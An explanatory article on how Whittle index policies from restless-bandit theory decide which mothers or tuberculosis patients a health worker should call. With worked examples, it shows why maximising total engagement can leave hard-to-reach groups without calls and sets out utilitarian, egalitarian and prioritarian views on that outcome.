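# How index policies for allocating scarce health outreach can neglect hard-to-reach groups

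## How do health programmes decide whom to call, and what is an index policy?

An index policy allocates a scarce resource by giving every candidate a score, called the index, and choosing those with the highest scores. A large maternal health programme in India began using such a policy in 2022 to decide which mothers a health worker should phone, and researchers have studied similar policies for tuberculosis patients. The scores come from a mathematical model called a restless bandit. They reflect how much contacting each person is expected to add to the programme's total, such as the number of people listening to health advice or taking their medicine. That total can rise even while the same hard-to-reach people go without a call week after week.

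The non-profit ARMMAN runs the Indian programme, mMitra, for pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. It sends them short recorded voice messages matched to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) puts the full course at 141 messages over 21 months. Many women stop listening well before the end. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), an account of the five-year project that built the scoring system.

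A live call from a health worker can bring back to the programme a woman who has a complaint, trouble with her phone, or no clear idea why the messages matter. But there are far more women than health workers can phone, so a person or a rule has to choose whom to call. One trial in the programme had 300 calls a week for 3,000 women. An earlier trial had fewer calls per woman. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, or about 3% of them. After seven weeks, the health workers had phoned about a fifth of the group.

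### The restless bandit

The term "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several arms and must choose which to pull. In the health version, each person is an arm and each call is a pull. In the classic problem, an arm stays exactly as it was unless the gambler pulls it, and an index policy is provably the best possible (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). The health version is called "restless" because people can change even when nobody calls them. A woman whom nobody phones may stop listening by next week, or start again without help.

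In the version that ARMMAN used, a woman is in one of two states each week. She is engaged (state 1) if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged (state 0) otherwise. The programme can call her (action 1) or not call her (action 0), which the literature names the active and passive actions. Her transition probabilities are the chances that she will be engaged next week. There are four, because the chance depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The uplift is the difference that a call makes to that chance. If a woman who has stopped listening has a 10% chance of being engaged next week without a call and a 40% chance with one, her uplift is 0.30.

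An engaged woman earns the programme a reward of 1 for that week, and a woman who is not engaged earns it 0. Later weeks count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: with γ = 0.9, an engaged week ten weeks from now counts for about a third of one today. Finally there is the budget, K calls a week for N women. The planner's problem is then

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,t}\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{i,t}\le K\ \text{ in every week } t.$$

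Here $s_{i,t}$ is woman i's state in week t, and $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if she gets a call that week. The goal is to choose calls that maximise the expected discounted total of engaged weeks across all women and all future weeks, with at most K calls a week.

The model leaves a lot out. It uses only each woman's current state, so it treats a woman who stopped listening last week the same as one who stopped three months ago if their transition probabilities are the same. It also assumes that the women don't influence one another and that the transition probabilities are known, though in practice the programme has to estimate them from old records.

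Even with these simplifications, nobody can find the best plan for a programme of realistic size by checking every possibility. With 3,000 women in two states each, there are $2^{3000}$ possible situations, a number with 904 digits, and a full plan must list whom to call in each one. A cleverer general method is unlikely to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem is hard because the women share one budget, so calling one woman this week means not calling another, and that choice affects every later week. Their proof holds even when every transition is certain, so the problem would be hard even without chance.

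### Putting a price on a call

The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way round this in 1988. He first loosened the budget, so that the programme had to keep to K calls a week only on average. It could then make 500 calls one week and 100 the next. This gives the planner more options, so the best total is at least as high as under the real, weekly limit.

The next step is to charge the planner for each call instead of counting calls, or equivalently to pay the planner a small subsidy each time a woman does not get one. The women then no longer compete for calls, because whether a call to one woman is worth its price depends only on her own transition probabilities and current state. This splits one enormous problem into N small ones, each with two states and two actions, which a computer can solve quickly.

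The tiny problems also yield a ranking. With no payment for withholding calls, the planner should call any woman for whom a call helps at all. A woman's Whittle index is the payment at which calling her and not calling her become equally good. *A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index* (Niño-Mora, 2020) describes the index as a critical price, meaning that calling is worthwhile exactly when a call costs no more than the index. (This assumes that the arm is indexable, which means that once not calling is the best choice in a state, it remains so as the payment rises.) Under the loosened budget, the planner would set the payment so that the average number of calls is K, and call everyone whose index is above it. To meet the real budget, Whittle suggested calling the K people with the highest indices each week.

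Whittle worked mainly with long-run average reward. The health studies use the discounted form, which Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, write out for mMitra in essentially these terms:

$$W_i(s)=\inf\{\,m: Q_i^m(s,0)=Q_i^m(s,1)\,\}$$

$$Q_i^m(s,a)=m\,\mathbf{1}[a=0]+R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s,a,s')\,V_i^m(s'),\qquad V_i^m(s)=\max_a Q_i^m(s,a)$$

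The letter m stands for the payment for not calling. $Q_i^m(s,a)$ is the expected total from woman i from now on if she is in state s, the planner takes action a this week, and every later choice is the best available. It is the sum of three parts: the payment m, which the planner collects only if there is no call (a = 0); this week's reward R(s), which is 1 if she is engaged; and the discounted value of her possible states next week, weighted by her transition probabilities $P_i$. $V_i^m(s)$ is the value of being in state s when the planner picks the better action. The top line gives the smallest payment at which the two actions have equal value.

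With only two states the formula shrinks. Set the two Q's equal, cancel what they have in common, and what remains is

$$W_i(s)=\gamma\times\text{uplift}_i(s)\times\big[V_i^m(1)-V_i^m(0)\big],\qquad m=W_i(s).$$

So the index is the uplift multiplied by the value, from next week on, of having this woman engaged rather than disengaged. That value is large if she tends to keep listening once she has started and tends not to come back without a call. It is close to a single week's reward if her state this week is a weak predictor of her state next week.

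In an invented example, three women are not currently listening, γ is 0.9, and a call has no effect on a woman who is already engaged. The bracket in the formula then equals 1/(1 − γ(stay − return)), where "stay" is the chance that an engaged woman remains engaged without a call and "return" is the chance that a disengaged woman comes back without one.

| | Returns without a call | Returns after a call | Uplift | Stays once engaged | Worth of being engaged | Whittle index |
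|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 90% | 3.57 | 0.96 |
| Bina | 50% | 85% | 0.35 | 60% | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Charu | 2% | 5% | 0.03 | 70% | 2.58 | 0.07 |

If only one call is available, the index policy assigns it to Asha. A call would help Bina slightly more next week, but she has an even chance of returning without one and often lapses again. Asha seldom returns without a call, but she usually stays once she is back. Charu comes last because a call hardly changes what she does.

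Running the policy each week takes very little computing. Mate and colleagues grouped women into 40 clusters, each with one set of transition probabilities, so they needed only 80 index values, one for each cluster in each of the two states. The system computes these values once. Each week it looks up every woman's value based on her cluster and whether she listened, ranks the women by value, and sends the top of the list to the health workers.

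### How close the index policy comes to the best plan

Calling the top K is a heuristic. Whittle conjectured that it would lose almost no reward in a large population, and two years later Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that he was nearly right. They let the number of arms and the number of calls grow in a fixed proportion, and proved that the best reward per arm under the strict budget approaches the best under the loosened budget, which only has to hold on average. Whether the index policy reaches that limit depends on a further condition.

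When there are very many arms, the share of them in each state changes smoothly and almost predictably, following a differential equation. The condition is that this equation has a globally stable equilibrium, meaning that the shares settle at the same mix wherever they start. Weber and Weiss proved that the index policy is asymptotically optimal when this condition holds. If the shares can cycle forever instead, the policy may keep losing reward however large the population gets. Weber and Weiss built an example where that happens, though their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses minuscule. A year later, in *Addendum to 'On an index policy for restless bandits'* (1991), they showed that arms with three states always meet the condition.

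Indexability does not guarantee asymptotic optimality, as the 1990 counterexample proves, though some papers on health programmes say it does, including those by Wang and colleagues and Nishtala and colleagues. Hong, Xie and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* that indexability is not enough, and add that the stability condition is hard to check except by simulation.

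Weber and Weiss's theorem also assumes identical arms, continuous time and long-run average reward, while ARMMAN's programme has women who differ, weekly decisions and discounted reward. Later theorems cover populations with several types of arm, under similar stability conditions, and the version with 40 clusters looks much like such a population. The newer version that Verma and colleagues describe predicts separate probabilities for each woman from her age, education, income and other registration details. According to *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the theorems for several types of arm do not apply to populations like this, where the variety of arms grows with their number. The case for the index in practice therefore rests more on experience than on proof. Niño-Mora's 2020 paper refers to three decades of numerical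 studies in which the policy was often close to the best possible. "Best" here means best for the discounted total, assuming the transition probabilities are correct.

### Other ways to choose

The most obvious alternative is to call the people most likely to drop out. ARMMAN and its research partners tried this before they turned to restless bandits. Nishtala and colleagues trained a model on women's registration details and first month of listening to predict which women would later listen properly to fewer than half of the messages they answered. In a pilot, calls did some good for the women whom the model had flagged. Of those assigned to get a call, 37.6% went on to listen well, against 23.3% of those who got none.

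Risk-based selection has two weaknesses. It flags too many people, with about a third of the 143,356 women in the data falling into the low-engagement group. It also doesn't measure how much a call would help. Of the three invented women, Charu is the most at risk, with a 98% chance of not listening next week, but a call to her achieves the least.

That argument is sound for the total, but the first test of the alternative was weak. Nishtala and colleagues took the 100 women with the highest Whittle indices in each group and found that 33.8% listened well in the group with calls and 19.9% in the group without. The gap was 14 percentage points, as it was among all the flagged women in the pilot. On those figures, the index was no better than a random draw from the flagged women at finding those who respond to a call. They presented the result as preliminary, and the evidence that the index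 does better comes from the later field trials.

Round robin calls people in a fixed order, regardless of risk or benefit. Mate and colleagues note that non-profits often use it because staff can run it without software and it covers a cross-section of the people enrolled. In their study the order was the date of enrolment, on ARMMAN's advice. Round robin needs no estimates, so estimation errors cannot affect it, and everyone is eventually called. However, at 225 calls a week, one pass through 7,668 women takes 34 weeks, and some of the calls go to women who are listening anyway.

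A myopic policy uses the transition probabilities but looks only one week ahead. It calls the K people for whom a call would most increase next week's engagement. In the two-state model, these are the people with the K largest uplifts, so the policy would call Bina. Mate and colleagues simulated a population of women like her, who sometimes lapse but return without a call, and women who may never return once they stop. Over 40 simulated weeks, the myopic policy did worse than calling people at random because it kept calling women who would have returned anyway.

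However, they chose that population to be difficult for the myopic policy, and in other populations the difference can almost disappear. In the simulations in *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026), where arms differed in their transition probabilities but shared one reward structure, the myopic and Whittle policies performed almost equally well. The short form of the index explains both results. If being engaged is worth about the same for everyone, ranking by uplift and ranking by index give the same list, and looking further ahead gains nothing. The lists differ when some people stay engaged for months after a call and others for a week.

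Round robin is the only one of these rules designed to spread calls. The Whittle policy tries to maximise the total number of engaged weeks across all women, and each week counts the same whoever the woman is and however many calls she has already had. At 300 calls a week, six weeks of calls could reach 1,800 women once each or 300 women six times each. If both schedules produced the same expected number of engaged weeks, they would score equally on the objective. ARMMAN did not want to call the same women repeatedly, so it asked for a limit of one call per woman within a set number of weeks, which Mate and colleagues added as a separate constraint. Neither this limit nor the objective requires that every woman be called at least once.

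## Why does maximising total engagement leave some people without calls?

Under an index policy, a woman gets a call only in weeks when fewer than K other women rank above her. If enough women of another kind always rank above her, she can go through the whole programme without a call. When each woman has only two possible states, the index has an exact formula, and we can use it to work out which women this happens to.

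### The index as a formula

A woman who is not engaged now has a chance $a_0$ of being engaged next week without a call and $a_1$ with one. If she is engaged now, these chances are $b_0$ and $b_1$. Her uplift from a call is then $a_1-a_0$ if she is not engaged and $b_1-b_0$ if she is.

Take a woman whose index is higher when she is not engaged, and set the payment m exactly at that higher index. While she is not engaged, calling and not calling are equally good. While she is engaged, her index is below the payment, so not calling is better. Never calling her is therefore as good as any other plan, and the values of her two states are

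$$V(1)=m+1+\gamma\,[\,b_0V(1)+(1-b_0)V(0)\,]$$

$$V(0)=m+\gamma\,[\,a_0V(1)+(1-a_0)V(0)\,]$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes m and leaves $V(1)-V(0)=1/(1-\gamma(b_0-a_0))$. Substituting this difference into the short form of the index gives the first formula below. The second formula comes from the same subtraction at a lower payment. At that payment the planner would call her whenever she is not engaged, so $a_1$ and $b_1$ replace $a_0$ and $b_0$.

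$$W(0)=\frac{\gamma\,(a_1-a_0)}{1-\gamma\,(b_0-a_0)}\qquad\qquad W(1)=\frac{\gamma\,(b_1-b_0)}{1-\gamma\,(b_1-a_1)}$$

These formulas apply whenever a call does more for a woman who has stopped listening than for one who hasn't, that is, when $a_1-a_0 > b_1-b_0$.

W(0) is the uplift multiplied by how long the gain lasts. Suppose a call raises a woman's chance of listening next week by 40 percentage points, and $b_0-a_0$ is 0.7. The gain is 0.7 times as large each following week, so it falls to 28 points, then about 20. It keeps shrinking because she may lapse again, and because she might have come back by then without the call. W(0) is the sum of these weekly gains, with later weeks discounted.

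If the other three probabilities stay the same, a woman with a lower chance of returning unaided (a smaller $a_0$) has a higher index and so moves up the list. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) studies a model where this effect stands alone, because every call restores the patient to adherence at once and so no patient is hard to reach. For a patient who is certainly not taking the medicine, the paper's formulas give an index of $r/(1-\gamma(1-p-q))$, where r is the value of one period of adherence, p the chance of lapsing and q the chance of recovering unaided. Among patients with the same r and p, those least likely to recover unaided therefore rank highest.

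### A worked example with three groups

An invented programme serves 100 women and can make 8 calls a week, with γ = 0.9. Forty are responsive, meaning they often stop engaging but half of them come back after a call. Thirty are hard to reach, and a call brings back only one in five. The other thirty are self-correcting, meaning they usually return within a week or two whether or not anyone calls.

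| | Women | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | Index when not engaged | Index when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Hard-to-reach | 30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Self-correcting | 30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A hard-to-reach woman has a lower index for two reasons. Her uplift from a call is 0.15, compared with 0.40 for a responsive woman, a ratio of 2.7. She also lapses sooner after re-engaging, so each success is worth about a quarter less. Together, these differences make the responsive woman's index 3.6 times as high as hers.

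Without any calls, the number of engaged women in each group settles where as many women return each week as lapse, which happens when the engaged share is $a_0/(a_0+1-b_0)$. This share is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, for the responsive group (13.3 women); 0.05/0.45, or 11%, for the hard-to-reach group (3.3 women); and 0.60/0.70, or 86%, for the self-correcting group (25.7 women). In total, 42.4 of the 100 women are engaged.

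Under the index policy, all eight calls go to responsive women who are not listening. Let E be the number of responsive women who are engaged. Each week 0.20E of them lapse. Of the 40 − E who are not engaged, 10% return unaided, and the eight calls bring back another 8 × 0.40 = 3.2. The numbers balance when

$$0.20E=0.10\,(40-E)+3.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=24.$$

Engagement in the responsive group rises from 33% to 60%, and total engagement rises from 42.4 to 53.0. The hard-to-reach group gets no calls and stays at 11%.

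This arithmetic uses the average number of responsive women who are not listening, which is 16. The number varies, and in a week when it drops below eight, the spare calls would go to hard-to-reach women. By a rough calculation, this would happen one week in a hundred.

No other rule could achieve a higher long-run total than the index policy. One extra call a week to responsive women who are not listening adds 0.40/(1 − 0.70) = 1.33 engaged women in the long run, and a call to anyone else adds less. Eight extra calls a week can therefore add at most 10.7, which is the gain the index policy achieves. In this example the probabilities are correct, everyone is eligible and the index finds the best plan, so the hard-to-reach women go without calls because the objective is to maximise total engagement.

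They also go without because calls are so scarce. A hard-to-reach woman who is not listening has a higher index than a responsive woman who is listening, 0.27 against 0.07, but lapsed responsive women rank above her and use up the calls. With more than about 11 calls a week, every responsive woman who lapsed would get a call straight away, and the remaining calls would go to the hard-to-reach. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, found something similar when scheduling jobs with deadlines. The Whittle policy maximised reward but was unfair between two classes of users, and the trade-off between fairness and profit shrank as capacity grew.

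### Simulations with many more people

Larger simulations show the same concentration of calls. *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation* (Prins, Mate and colleagues, 2020) simulated 500 tuberculosis patients over 180 days, with 25 calls a day. In its model, the health worker can find out whether a patient is taking the medicine only by calling, so the policy ranks patients by the probability that they are taking it. The simulation drew transition probabilities at random and kept only patients for whom a call is worthwhile when they are unlikely to be taking the medicine. On average, 378 of the 500 patients never got a call, while the others got one every four or five days.

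Many of the patients who got no calls in this simulation were doing badly. On average, 322 of the 500 patients took their medicine on half the days or fewer, and only 122 got any calls, so at least 200 had both poor adherence and no calls. Some patients who never get a call may not need one. In the three-group example, half of the 60 women who get no calls are the self-correcting women, who do well anyway.

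Calls were even more concentrated when Prins and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the records of 7,676 people in an Indian tuberculosis pilot. About 457 of 500 simulated patients never got a call, and about 15 got one every day. But adherence in the pilot was very high. About 401 of the 500 took their medicine on at least 163 of the 180 days, so at least 358 of the patients without calls were among them. Counting calls alone would make this policy look worse than the first one, though far fewer of the patients without calls had low adherence.

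*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) reports a run with 100 arms, 10 calls a round and 1,000 rounds. An even split would have given each arm 100 calls. Almost half of the arms never got a call, while 30% got more than 50.

In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two patients competing for one call a day for a year, and repeated it 1,000 times with random transition probabilities. In 515 of the runs, one patient's lowest possible index was above the other's highest, so the first patient got all 365 calls, whatever happened to either of them. In most of the remaining runs, the two got roughly equal numbers of calls. In all the runs, a call would have helped whichever patient got it, so a patient who got none went without only because the other gained more.

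Patients given random probabilities may differ from one another more or less than real patients do, so none of these percentages is a forecast for an actual programme. They do show that the policy can leave a large share of people without calls even when the set of people is not unusual.

### Can neglect feed on itself?

Li and Varakantham suggest that maximising total engagement can leave some people without calls. A person who gets no calls slips into a bad state, where a call can do little for her, so she continues to get none. They add that this could happen to whole communities.

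In the two-state model, a woman who stops listening can move up or down the call list, depending on when a call helps most. If the uplift is larger for women who have stopped listening, as in the three-group example, lapsing raises a woman's index and moves her up. The vicious circle arises only if calls work best on women who are already engaged, because lapsing then moves them down.

Prins and colleagues also simulated patients of that second kind, for whom a call is worthwhile only when they are probably taking their medicine. On average, 474 of 500 patients never got a call, and 24 got one every day. The daily calls keep those 24 adherent, which keeps their indices high, while the other patients' indices drift down and stay low.

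A more realistic model might add a third state, such as having left the programme for good. Delaying a call would then matter a great deal, because a woman could lapse from a state where a call helps into one where it no longer does. The standard two-state model cannot represent this.

### The case for concentrating calls

In the three-group example, moving a weekly call from a responsive woman to a hard-to-reach one loses 1.33 engaged women and gains 0.33, so the total falls by one. If good means engagement, the call does four times as much good where the index policy sends it. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit no matter who receives it, would leave the call where it is.

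Two-thirds of the responsive women, who get the calls, would be disengaged without them, and almost everyone in a programme like mMitra is poor. The index policy does the hard-to-reach women no direct harm, since they are as engaged as they would be if there were no calls. The table shows what some other ways of using the eight calls would achieve.

| Who gets the eight calls | Responsive engaged | Hard-to-reach engaged | Self-correcting engaged | Total engaged of 100 |
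|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% | 11% | 86% | 42.4 |
| The eight highest indices | 60% | 11% | 86% | 53.0 |
| Eight women at random | 40% | 14% | 86% | 46.0 |
| Hard-to-reach women who are not listening | 33% | 20% | 86% | 45.0 |

This defence is weaker when the difference between the groups is smaller, but the policy ignores the size of the difference. If the hard-to-reach women had an index of 0.96 instead of 0.27, they would still rank below women at 0.97 and get no calls, even though sharing the calls would barely reduce total engagement. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* about the Whittle index, which they call a measure of "long-term budget efficiency": a person who is only slightly less efficient may never receive anything. To defend concentrating calls on utilitarian grounds, a programme therefore needs to know how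 much more the people at the top of the list gain than those just below the cut-off.

The defence also assumes that the tenth call works as well as the first. In the example, each responsive woman gets a call about every five weeks for as long as she is enrolled, and the uplift stays at 0.40. Prins and colleagues point out that patients may find very frequent calls overbearing, which would make later calls less effective. If so, spreading the calls could raise total engagement. They also argue that health workers may stop using a tool that sends them to some patients every day and never to others. That would be a loss by utilitarian standards too, though they don't test it in their simulations.

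Finally, the objective measures listening, but the programme's purpose is to improve health. If the messages matter more to a woman with no other source of advice, a week of her listening should count for more. Valuing her engaged weeks four times as highly would multiply her index by four. This would put the hard-to-reach women at 1.07, just above the responsive ones. Maximising total health could therefore mean calling different women than maximising total engagement would.

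### Equal shares or the worst-off first

An egalitarian objects to the unequal treatment itself. Herlihy and colleagues consider equal shares of the resource, as in round robin, the simplest form of egalitarianism, and they want everyone to have at least some chance of a call. They prefer to equalise access rather than outcomes because the programme controls whom it phones but only indirectly influences what people do afterwards. They also expect that equalising outcomes would take a lot of resources, since people differ so much in how readily they adhere.

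In the three-group example, phone calls cannot close the gap in engagement between hard-to-reach and self-correcting women. Even if every hard-to-reach woman got a call every week, only 36% of them would be engaged, while 86% of the self-correcting women are engaged without any calls.

Equal shares have their own drawback, because some resources go to people who would do well without them. Killian and colleagues illustrate this with a diabetes programme that has a limited number of blood sugar monitors. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, a second improves more slowly, and a third improves without one. Giving monitors to the first two groups seems fair, but equal shares would also give some to the third, leaving fewer for the other two. Likewise, calling women at random in the three-group example sends 30% of the calls to women who hardly need them. The total drops from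 53.0 to 46.0, and the hard-to-reach group gains only two or three percentage points.

Prioritarians add up benefits, as utilitarians do, but give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. In the example, a hard-to-reach woman's engaged weeks would have to count at least four times as much as a responsive woman's for the call to go to her. A prioritarian who gave them double weight would therefore allocate the calls exactly as the utilitarian does.

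If this priority is absolute, the programme follows the maximin rule and maximises the outcome of the worst-off group, however much others lose. Here it would send all eight calls to the hard-to-reach women, who would rise from 11% to 20% and still be the worst-off group. The responsive women would get no calls, and the total would fall by eight. Killian and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which maximin gives all the resources to a group that would barely benefit however much it received.

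Herlihy and colleagues define the "worst-off" as people deprived of the algorithm's attention, meaning that they get no calls or have no guaranteed chance of one. By that definition, the self-correcting women are as badly off as the hard-to-reach. The definition suits an argument about equal access, but a prioritarian who cares about people's health needs one based on how they fare without help.

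### Do the people in most need gain the most?

Maximising total engagement conflicts with helping the worst-off people when others gain more from calls. In the three-group example, an extra weekly call adds 1.33 engaged women in the middle group, compared with 0.33 in the group with the lowest unaided engagement and 0.14 in the best-off group.

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headache, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. They used people's characteristics to predict how each would fare without the treatment, and compared this baseline risk with the treatment's estimated effect. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average,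 but people with similar risk often differed widely in how much they gained.

They then found that, when effects could be estimated accurately, giving the treatment to those with the largest estimated effect did substantially better than giving it to those with the highest risk. It usually also did better under welfare functions that favour the badly off, including one whose weights rise steeply with a person's risk. So even a planner who strongly prefers to help those in need might do better by choosing people by estimated effect.

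That finding depends on accurate estimates, which Sharma and Wilder got by letting their model see part of the outcomes in advance. No real programme can do this, and in most of these trials the information normally collected was not enough to predict who would benefit. Their comparison shows what a planner would gain from knowing the effects. A phone programme that has to estimate uplift from limited records may gain much less.

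Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cash transfers in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. They used data from a charity's programme in Kenya to predict how deprived each household was and how much it would gain from the money. Choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Haushofer and colleagues showed that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion.

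Neither study concerns repeated phone calls. Cash reaches everyone who is sent it, whereas some of the hard-to-reach women may not pick up the phone. The studies are evidence against the idea that helping the neediest first will automatically do the most good. They don't show that the neediest should get nothing, since both compare rules for choosing recipients once, whereas an index policy can pass over the same person every week for two years.

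Health researchers continue to design policies that select patients by benefit. In *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population*, Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie (2026) designed an index policy for care programmes with limited places and tested it in simulations based on US Medicare and Medicaid data. The policy selects patients whose "adjusted impactability", a measure of the long-term effect of treating or not treating them, is above a threshold. They added a limit on the death rate so that the policy cannot improve its score by allowing more deaths. But the limit applies to the population as a whole, so it does not guarantee treatment to any particular person or group.

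### Benefiting from a call and benefiting from help

A woman can need help and still benefit little from a phone call. Her need depends on how she would fare without help, while her uplift depends on both her circumstances and the kind of help offered. If she shares a phone with her husband, and he has it during the health worker's office hours, a daytime call will achieve little and her index will be low. An evening call or a home visit might work well. The index ranks women only for the kind of help included in the model, so a low value is not evidence that other kinds would fail.

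Even so, offering a different kind of help would not always change the ranking. In the three-group example, a home visit that cost the same as a call would have to bring back 60% of the hard-to-reach women, instead of 20%, to rank as high as a call to a responsive woman. Visits usually cost more, and because these women lapse so quickly, even a visit that worked every time would rank below the call if it cost more than about 1.7 times as much.

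A visit that solved the underlying problem, for instance by registering a phone number the woman can answer herself, might be worth far more. It would raise her chance of staying engaged in every later week and make later calls to her more effective. The two-state model leaves out this benefit because a contact in the model can change whether a woman is engaged next week but not her transition probabilities.

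## What does it mean for an index to fail, and does that explain the neglect?

In the three-group example, the index found the best possible plan, and the hard-to-reach women still got no calls. But a Whittle index can also fail mathematically, and a programme that finds it never phones some of its members might reasonably suspect this first. For some models of a person, there is no single payment at which calling her stops being worthwhile, so any number the computer returns for her is arbitrary. For other models, the index exists, but ranking people by it gives a poor total benefit.

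### When does a person have an index?

Take one woman and a payment m for not calling her. Let B(m) be the set of her states in which not calling is optimal. She is indexable if

$$m\le m'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B(m)\subseteq B(m').$$

As the payment rises from very low (in effect a fine for not calling) to very high, the set grows from none of her states to all of them, and no state leaves once it has joined. Her index in a state is the payment at which that state joins. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, point out that the usual wording of this definition is ambiguous, because at some payments several plans are equally good and it does not specify which to count. Their stricter version covers every optimal plan, and they prove that each state has a unique index exactly when the arm is indexable in that sense.

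It may seem obvious that a higher payment for not calling makes not calling more attractive. The catch is that the payment applies to later weeks too. Write $A_s(m)=Q^m(s,0)-Q^m(s,1)$ for the advantage of not calling in state s. If the payment rises by one unit, the planner gains that unit this week by not calling, but a call now might lead to more no-call weeks later, each of which also earns the higher payment. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* writes the balance in essentially this form:

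$$\frac{dA_s}{dm}=1+\gamma\,(N_0-N_1)$$

Here $N_0$ is the expected discounted number of no-call weeks from next week on if nobody calls her now, and $N_1$ is the same number if somebody does. The right-hand side also equals the total discounted number of calls she will get if somebody calls her now, minus the total if nobody does. The advantage can therefore shrink as the payment rises only if calling her now lowers that total.

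### Why two states are always safe

With two observed states and discounting, this never happens. Let D(m) = V(1) − V(0) be the value of being engaged rather than not, so that $A_s(m)=m-\gamma\times\text{uplift}_s\times D(m)$. There are only four plans for one woman: never call, always call, call only when she is not engaged, and call only when she is engaged. Under the first two, the payment adds the same amount to V(1) and V(0), so D does not depend on m and the slope of $A_s$ is 1.

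If the plan is to call only when she is not engaged, the planner collects m in the engaged state and not in the other. Subtracting the two value equations gives $D=(1+m)/(1-\gamma(b_0-a_1))$, and the slopes are

$$\frac{dA_0}{dm}=1-\frac{\gamma(a_1-a_0)}{1-\gamma(b_0-a_1)}=\frac{1-\gamma(b_0-a_0)}{1-\gamma(b_0-a_1)},\qquad \frac{dA_1}{dm}=\frac{1-\gamma(b_1-a_1)}{1-\gamma(b_0-a_1)}.$$

The fourth plan gives the same two numerators in the opposite order, with denominator $1-\gamma(b_1-a_0)$. All of these quantities are positive, because two probabilities differ by at most 1 and γ is below 1. The best plan changes as m rises, but $A_s$ has no jumps, so it keeps rising and crosses zero exactly once. For a responsive woman who is not listening, each extra unit of payment adds at least 0.51 to the advantage of not calling her.

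The proof holds whether or not a call helps a woman, and whether or not it helps more when she has stopped listening. Every arm in the basic maternal health model is therefore indexable, whatever transition probabilities the programme estimates. So a missing index cannot explain why that model leaves women without calls.

### A three-state example that fails

The rule can fail once there is a third state. In this invented case, γ = 0.9 and Divya is at a fork, the only week in which the programme can move her recorded messages to a time when she can answer the phone. If a health worker calls now, Divya will enter a permanent state worth 5/9 of an engaged week every week, with no further contact needed. If nobody calls, she will enter a permanent state where she listens only in weeks when someone phones her, worth 1 in weeks with a call and 0 otherwise. The fork week itself is worth 0 either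 way.

The comparison is easier to read with m as a price for each call.

| Plan | Engaged weeks (discounted) | Calls (discounted) | Net value at price m | Best when m is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every week from now on | 5 | 10 | 5 − 10m | below −4 |
| Do not call now, then call every week | 9 | 9 | 9 − 9m | between −4 and 0.5 |
| Call now, then never again | 5 | 1 | 5 − m | between 0.5 and 5 |
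| Never call | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 5 |

At the fork, not calling is optimal when the price per call, m, is between −4 and 0.5, calling is optimal between 0.5 and 5, and not calling is optimal again above 5. When the price is low, skipping this call and phoning her every week afterwards is better because it yields more engagement. At a moderate price, those nine later calls cost too much, and the single call at the fork is better. In the region where the order reverses, calling now uses one call and avoids nine discounted calls later, so the advantage of not calling has a slope of 1 − 9 = −8 in m.

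No single number describes Divya's priority. The formula used for mMitra takes the lowest payment at which the two actions are equally good, which is −4 for her. In the three-group example, this would rank her below every other woman, including those for whom a call does almost nothing. Yet one call to her now would bring five discounted engaged weeks, compared with 0.97 for the next best call. Without that call, she would enter the state where her index is 1, just above the responsive women, and the programme would then phone her every week.

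A binary search can go wrong in a different way, because its result can depend on its starting points. The search begins with a low payment at which calling is better and a high one at which not calling is better, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose endpoints still have this property. If it starts from −10 and 10, the first midpoint is 0, where not calling is better, and the search ends at −4, which would put Divya last. If it starts from −5 and 8, the first midpoint is 1.5, where calling is better, and the search ends at 5, which would put her first.

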